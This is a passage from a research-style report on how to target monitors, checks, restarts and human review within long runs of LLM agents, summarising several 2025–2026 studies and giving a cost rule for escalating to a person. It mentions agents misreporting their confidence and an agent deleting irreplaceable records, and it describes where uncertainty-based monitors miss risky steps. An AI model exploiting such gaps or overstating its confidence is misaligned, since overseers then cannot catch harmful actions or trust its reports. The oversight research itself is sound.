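The NRC has since developed a family of methods, IDHEAS, that requires the analyst to spell out more of this reasoning. Its version for assessing plant events divides an action into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating between teams. For each of the five, the analyst estimates the chance of failure from the conditions that affect it. The method combines these estimates by the product rule, then allows for the chance that the crew runs out of time.

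In IDHEAS, the analyst also works out how the failure of one action changes the context of the next, rather than only choosing one of five levels of dependence, as the NRC explains in its guidance on the dependency model. For example, a crew that takes ten minutes too long to find a leak has ten minutes less to isolate it, and a crew that has blamed the wrong pipe may then close the wrong valve. Both errors make the second action more likely to fail, but an extra ten minutes would help only the first crew, because the second would need someone to question its diagnosis.

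## Does it pay to concentrate checks on uncertain steps?

Managers of a nuclear plant can decide in advance where a second operator will be most useful, because operators follow a written procedure. An agent decides on its steps as it goes, so anyone who wants to check only some of them has to choose which ones during the run.

The two 100-step tasks from the start of the report show how much the choice of which steps to check can matter. The agent completes each task half the time. Suppose a developer can make only ten checks per run, and each check halves the chance of error at its step. A check could be a vote among several proposed actions, or a review by a second model or a person.

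In the uniform task, the checks lower the error rate of ten steps from 0.69% to 0.35%, which raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.52 wherever they go. In the concentrated task, checking a hard step raises its success probability from 0.707 to 0.854. If the developer finds each hard step with probability h, the success rate becomes

P(success) ≈ (0.707 + 0.146h)²

| Task | Where the ten checks go | Success rate |
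|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any ten steps | 0.52 |
| Concentrated | Both hard steps and eight others | 0.73 |
| Concentrated | Each hard step found half the time | 0.61 |
| Concentrated | Ten steps at random | 0.52 |

Checks can also do harm by replacing a right action with a wrong one. If each check on an easy step had a 1% chance of doing this, the eight wasted checks would lower the 0.73 to 0.67. Checking all 100 steps would lower it to 0.27, which is far worse than no checks. Checking a few steps can therefore work better than checking every step, even when checks take no time or compute.

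### Signals for choosing a step

The entropy of the next action is the signal that needs the least extra computation, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities. *CARL* found that entropy tends to be higher where the choice of action matters. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding*, found a similar link in an agent that answers questions about videos. They found that 79% of the turns they classed as critical branching points had higher entropy than the average for the run.

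Entropy also changes over a run, possibly for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of a step. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents experiment to discover the hidden rules of three artificial worlds. In GLM-4.5's runs, median token entropy fell during the run, then rose when the model wrote its final answer. Luo and colleagues take the fall as a sign that agents lock onto early assumptions. Entropy could also have fallen because the agent had learned something or because its text had become repetitive.

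A developer who checks every step above a fixed entropy would make most of the checks near the beginning and at the very end of a run. If the agent settled on a wrong rule, the developer would check few of the steps that built on it. Comparing each step's entropy with that of other steps at the same stage would correct for the general decline in entropy, but not for the agent's confidence in something false.

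Disagreement between samples can be used to measure uncertainty even when a company hides its model's probabilities. The developer samples the model's next action, say, five times and counts how many samples agree. One measure is the margin, the share of votes for the most popular action minus the share for the runner-up. A 3–1–1 split gives a margin of 0.4, and a unanimous vote gives 1. Disagreement can be harmless, since five sensible ways to begin a search may all differ. The samples can also agree on a mistake, as when an agent always takes a marriage in 1979 for a current one.

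Asking an agent how confident it is is easy, but the answers are often useless. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that the model Gemma stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps. Agents are also slow to predict failure. In *BAGEN* (2026), models predicted success more than 70% of the time on runs that later failed, even after using 60% of their budget.

A developer can instead train a separate model to score steps, as Rahman and colleagues did with Scout. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, explain why this is difficult for agents. Human labels are expensive, nobody can estimate a step's value by rerunning it if the step sends an email, and a scorer trained on one kind of task often does poorly on another. Their alternative compares the agent's model with an earlier version of the same model, from before it learned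 by trial and reward:

score = β × ln(P_trained(action) / P_earlier(action))

where β is a constant from the training. The score is high if training made the action more likely. Oh and colleagues prove that it equals the action's advantage over the model's average action, provided training reached its optimum. They report that it predicts failed runs better than confidence measures do. But training can also strengthen a bad habit that happened to earn rewards, and such a habit would score well.

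These signals probably wouldn't stop the agent that deletes the only copy of the customer records, because that step is decisive but not hard. To catch it, a developer would need a rule that applies to all deletions, however sure the agent is.

### Where help changes the result

A signal can predict that a run will fail without showing at which step to intervene. Li and colleagues tested both abilities on 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma and Qwen models, in three benchmarks. In each run, they returned to every step except the last, inserted a message and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations in total. They tried four kinds of message: a reflection by the agent's own model, a critic's comments, a next action written by a stronger model, and advice based on notes about past failures.

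They examined the signals most closely on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. A classifier using 14 measures of uncertainty could tell failed runs from successful ones fairly well. Given one of each, it ranked the failed run as riskier up to 73% of the time. Finding the steps where the advice would help most was much harder. The best single measure was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own step was right. Within a typical failed run, that measure's ranking of the steps had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much the advice helped at each one.

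Locating the first error didn't show where help would do the most good either. In failed runs that help could rescue, a language model usually placed the first error in the last third of the run, but help did the most good in the middle. Helping at a step judged wrong even gained less than helping at a step judged right, perhaps because a message that arrives after a wrong action comes too late.

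Help also disrupted successful runs. In AppWorld, a message at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this loss is due to chance, because these runs were selected because they had succeeded, and an agent may fail when it repeats the second half of such a run.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict, from all 14 measures, how much the final score would change if the agent got help at each step. The monitor intervened only when the predicted change was above a threshold, which they set so that it would disturb between 5% and 30% of successful runs. It raised scores in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 percentage points on average. It beat the best of five earlier methods in 11 of the 12 combinations, by an average of 2.9 points.

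The gains were uneven. On household tasks in a text world, the Qwen agent's score rose from 52.5% to 78.4% when the monitor could review a finished run and return to an earlier step, but on AppWorld it rose only from 65.5% to 66.5%. Intervening once in every AppWorld run, regardless of uncertainty, lowered that agent's score by 9.9 points, so a large part of the monitor's value came from choosing which runs to leave alone.

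### Extra sampling when the votes split

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) compared uniform and targeted use of extra compute in agents that use websites. One method sampled five actions at every step and took the most popular. Another passed the candidates to an arbiter, a further call to the same model, which picked one. The targeted method called the arbiter only if the vote was close enough and otherwise took the most popular action.

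| Method | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per step | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority of five | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Arbiter only when the margin was small | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

The targeted method did best on both benchmarks and used fewer tokens than calling the arbiter at every step. It also used fewer than majority voting on WebArena-Lite, though slightly more on Online-Mind2Web. But the last row uses the threshold that worked best on the same tasks. The method's success rate on WebArena-Lite averaged 45.6% across all the thresholds and both disagreement measures that Lee and colleagues tried. That is 2.8 points above calling the arbiter at every step, a small difference for a benchmark of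 165 tasks run three times each.

The targeted arbiter probably helped partly by causing less harm. In one run, nine of ten samples agreed on an action, but the arbiter chose the tenth sample's action and the run failed. Runs in which the arbiter never overruled a large majority succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for other runs. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because longer runs give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority and are also more likely to fail. Still, when Lee and colleagues grouped tasks by disagreement, the arbiter did worse than a simple majority where the votes mostly agreed and better where they didn't.

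Lee and colleagues' targeted method called the arbiter on roughly 40% to 60% of steps, so their results don't show that only a few steps matter. The method also sampled five actions at every step to measure the disagreement among them, so on WebArena-Lite it used about four times as much compute as an agent that samples once.

### Selective verification of coding steps

A signal that takes less compute allows more selective checking. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) used a small, 4-billion-parameter model to score each action a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives, and the small model picked the best.

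To train it, they took 500 successful runs by strong agents and sampled five actions at each step from weaker and stronger models. They executed these actions to see the immediate results, and GPT-5.6 then graded them. The table shows results on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to the same agent without checks and treat the small model as free.

| Steps checked | Judge | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
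|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| All | The agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| All | Small model, untrained | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected | Small model, untrained | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Selected | Small model, trained | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The third and fourth rows use the same untrained model, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of selecting which steps to check. Checking about a tenth of the steps worked at least as well as checking all of them, at a little over half the cost. The trained model did slightly better while checking fewer than 4% of steps.

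The gains are small, about nine extra problems out of 500, and scores varied by about a point when Zou and colleagues repeated the evaluations. For MiniMax, they also tuned the threshold on 202 of the test problems. The DeepSeek result is cleaner because they fixed one threshold for all versions and trained the small model without any of DeepSeek's actions.

In a preliminary experiment, an agent solved 76.6% of problems when it was checked only at "closeout" steps, where it was finishing up. These were 4% of all steps. Checks at regular intervals did not bring the same benefit, which suggests that the placement of the checks mattered, not just their lower number. A developer without a trained scorer could start by checking only closeout steps.

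### Restarting a run early

A developer can abandon a run that looks likely to fail, rather than correct a step in it. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. It makes no decisions in the first 20 steps because early signs are unreliable.

A developer first chooses what share of the runs that would have succeeded the monitor may stop by mistake. With a threshold meant to stop 5% of them, the monitor caught 30.5% of failing runs by a Qwen3.6-27B agent and saved 20.4% of its tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. With a threshold meant to stop 25%, the monitor caught 68.3% of failing runs.

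Wang and colleagues then compared two ways of restarting, both with a fresh conversation. A cold restart kept nothing from the abandoned run. The other offered the agent that run's code changes, which it could inspect, apply or ignore. The table tracks 100 typical runs with the 25% allowance, using counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Cold restart | Restart with saved changes |
|---|---|---|
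| Failing runs stopped | 23 | 23 |
| Of these, rescued | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Good runs stopped | 16 | 16 |
| Of these, lost | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Change in problems solved | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| Extra tokens | 18% | 44% |

With cold restarts, false alarms cancelled almost the whole gain. Saving the changes helped mainly by making false alarms less harmful. Of the 5-point difference between the two methods, 3 points come from losing fewer good runs. The monitor was equally accurate in both cases.

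Giving agents constant advice instead could lower their scores. Feedback from a stronger model raised a weaker Qwen agent from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the 27B agent from 66.6% to 63.4%.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested whether early monitors recognize bad runs or merely hard problems. They used 147,002 recorded runs by four combinations of model and harness. After 20,000 tokens, their monitors could rank runs on different problems slightly better than chance. Given a successful and a failed run on the same problem, they picked the successful one about 50% of the time. A monitor adapted from Wang and colleagues' did no better. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long runs.

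Srinivasan and colleagues also compared restarting runs by the monitor's score with restarting the same share at random, which most studies don't do. They limited each problem to 75,000 tokens in total. With SWE-agent and Qwen3.5, restarting by score solved 20.7% of problems, restarting at random solved 18.7%, and letting every run continue solved 28.7%. Nearly all of the difference between the two restart methods came from which problems the monitor restarted, not from which runs of a problem. It tended not to restart runs on easy problems.

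Continuing a run beat both kinds of restart in 216 of the 224 settings tested, and it used fewer tokens. A restart after 20,000 tokens discards the work so far and leaves only 55,000 tokens for the new attempt. Shen and colleagues calculated the gains from restarting by assuming that only runs that would have failed are restarted, but a real monitor might also restart runs that would have succeeded.

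### Going back a few steps

An agent can keep some of its progress by returning to an earlier step instead of the beginning. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Recovery* on failed runs by an agent that operates a computer with mouse and keyboard. They restored the computer to one of four points and gave the agent up to five new attempts from there. The points were the beginning, the step before the mistake a language model had identified, a step the language model recommended, and a random earlier step.

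Starting from any of the three later points worked better than starting from the beginning with the same number of attempts, especially when there were few attempts. Even the random step did better, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping progress rather than from locating the mistake precisely. Each attempt from the middle also has fewer steps left to get wrong. The experiment used only runs already known to have failed, so it doesn't measure how much is lost by interrupting good runs.

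In their test, Bang and colleagues restored the computer perfectly, which is often impossible in real use. Agents rarely tried to undo their own mistakes unless told to. When instructed to recover a particular earlier state, they succeeded more than ten times as often, but a poor recovery attempt could make the run worse.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, found that untrained agents gained little from just having the option to rewind to an earlier step, and sometimes did worse. They trained an agent to decide when to rewind and to take notes on what it had learned. On MineSweeper, a puzzle about avoiding hidden mines, rewinding raised its success rate from 58.8% to 63.5%. With up to three attempts and its notes, it reached 95.3%, all within the same limit of 60 model calls. MineSweeper suits this method unusually well, because an agent that hits a mine learns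 where it is, and the mine is still there after the rewind.

### When to ask a person

None of these experiments had a person review an agent's steps, but the same reasoning gives a rule for when to ask one. A review is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer would catch and correct the error, L is the expected loss from an uncorrected error, and c is the loss from the review itself, including the reviewer's time and the harm from sometimes blocking a correct action.

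The loss depends on whether someone can undo the action:

L = u × R + (1 − u) × D

where u is the chance that someone notices the error later and reverses it, R is the cost of reversing it, and D is the damage if nobody does.

Suppose an agent repairing a shop's shipping fee has a 30% chance of editing the wrong function. Tests would catch that error 95% of the time, and fixing it would then cost 1 euro. If the tests missed it, it would cost the shop 100 euros. The expected loss from a wrong choice is therefore 5.95 euros. A review that catches 80% of errors is worth 0.30 × 0.8 × 5.95, or about 1.40 euros. If the review costs 3 euros, the agent should go ahead without asking for one.

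The same agent is 99% sure that a folder contains only temporary files and wants to delete it. If it is wrong, the shop permanently loses records worth 5,000 euros. A review is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 5,000, or 40 euros, and would pay for itself even if the chance of error were only 1 in 1,300. A rule based on uncertainty alone would have triggered a review of the first action but not this one.

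The most doubtful number in this rule is p. An agent that states a confidence of 1.0 at most steps implies that p is zero at those steps, so it would not ask for a check there. A developer can get a better estimate by counting how often past actions of the same type were wrong. It is usually much easier to tell whether an action can be undone, so sending irreversible and expensive actions to a person is a reasonable default even without a good uncertainty signal.

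If there are more requests than the reviewer has time to check, those with the most value per minute of review should go first. Sending more requests also tends to lower d. In the reactor example, Bell and Swain assumed that a second operator who trusted a colleague would miss about half of the errors. A reviewer who has just approved fifty correct actions may read the next one no more carefully than that operator would.

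### What targeting reveals about concentration

Zou and colleagues' results allow a rough test of the small-slips view. Their trained model checked about 1.6 steps per run. If MiniMax's failures came from equal risks at each of its 46 steps, even perfect checks at 1.6 of them would raise its success rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. For DeepSeek, equal risks would allow a gain of less than one point. Both models actually gained 1.7 points. Given the noise in the scores, this is modest evidence that some steps carried much more risk than others.

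This doesn't show that those steps were hard steps within otherwise easy tasks. The small model may have selected steps mostly from difficult problems, where every step was riskier, just as the restart monitors mostly detected hard problems. To distinguish these explanations, Zou and colleagues would have to compare their selected steps with the same number of random steps in the same runs.

A developer learns much less from a targeting method that fails. Suppose entropy finds each hard step in the concentrated task only a fifth of the time. The ten checks then raise the success rate to 0.54, compared with 0.52 for random checks. A test with 500 runs of each method could easily miss that difference, and the developer might conclude that errors are spread evenly when all of the risk lies in two steps.

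A fairer test would first find the important steps by replaying runs many times, then give help only at those steps and compare the results with those from helping at random steps. Li and colleagues' continuations come close, since they cover every step. But the team ran each kind of help only once per step, so the step that looks best in any run may look that way by chance.
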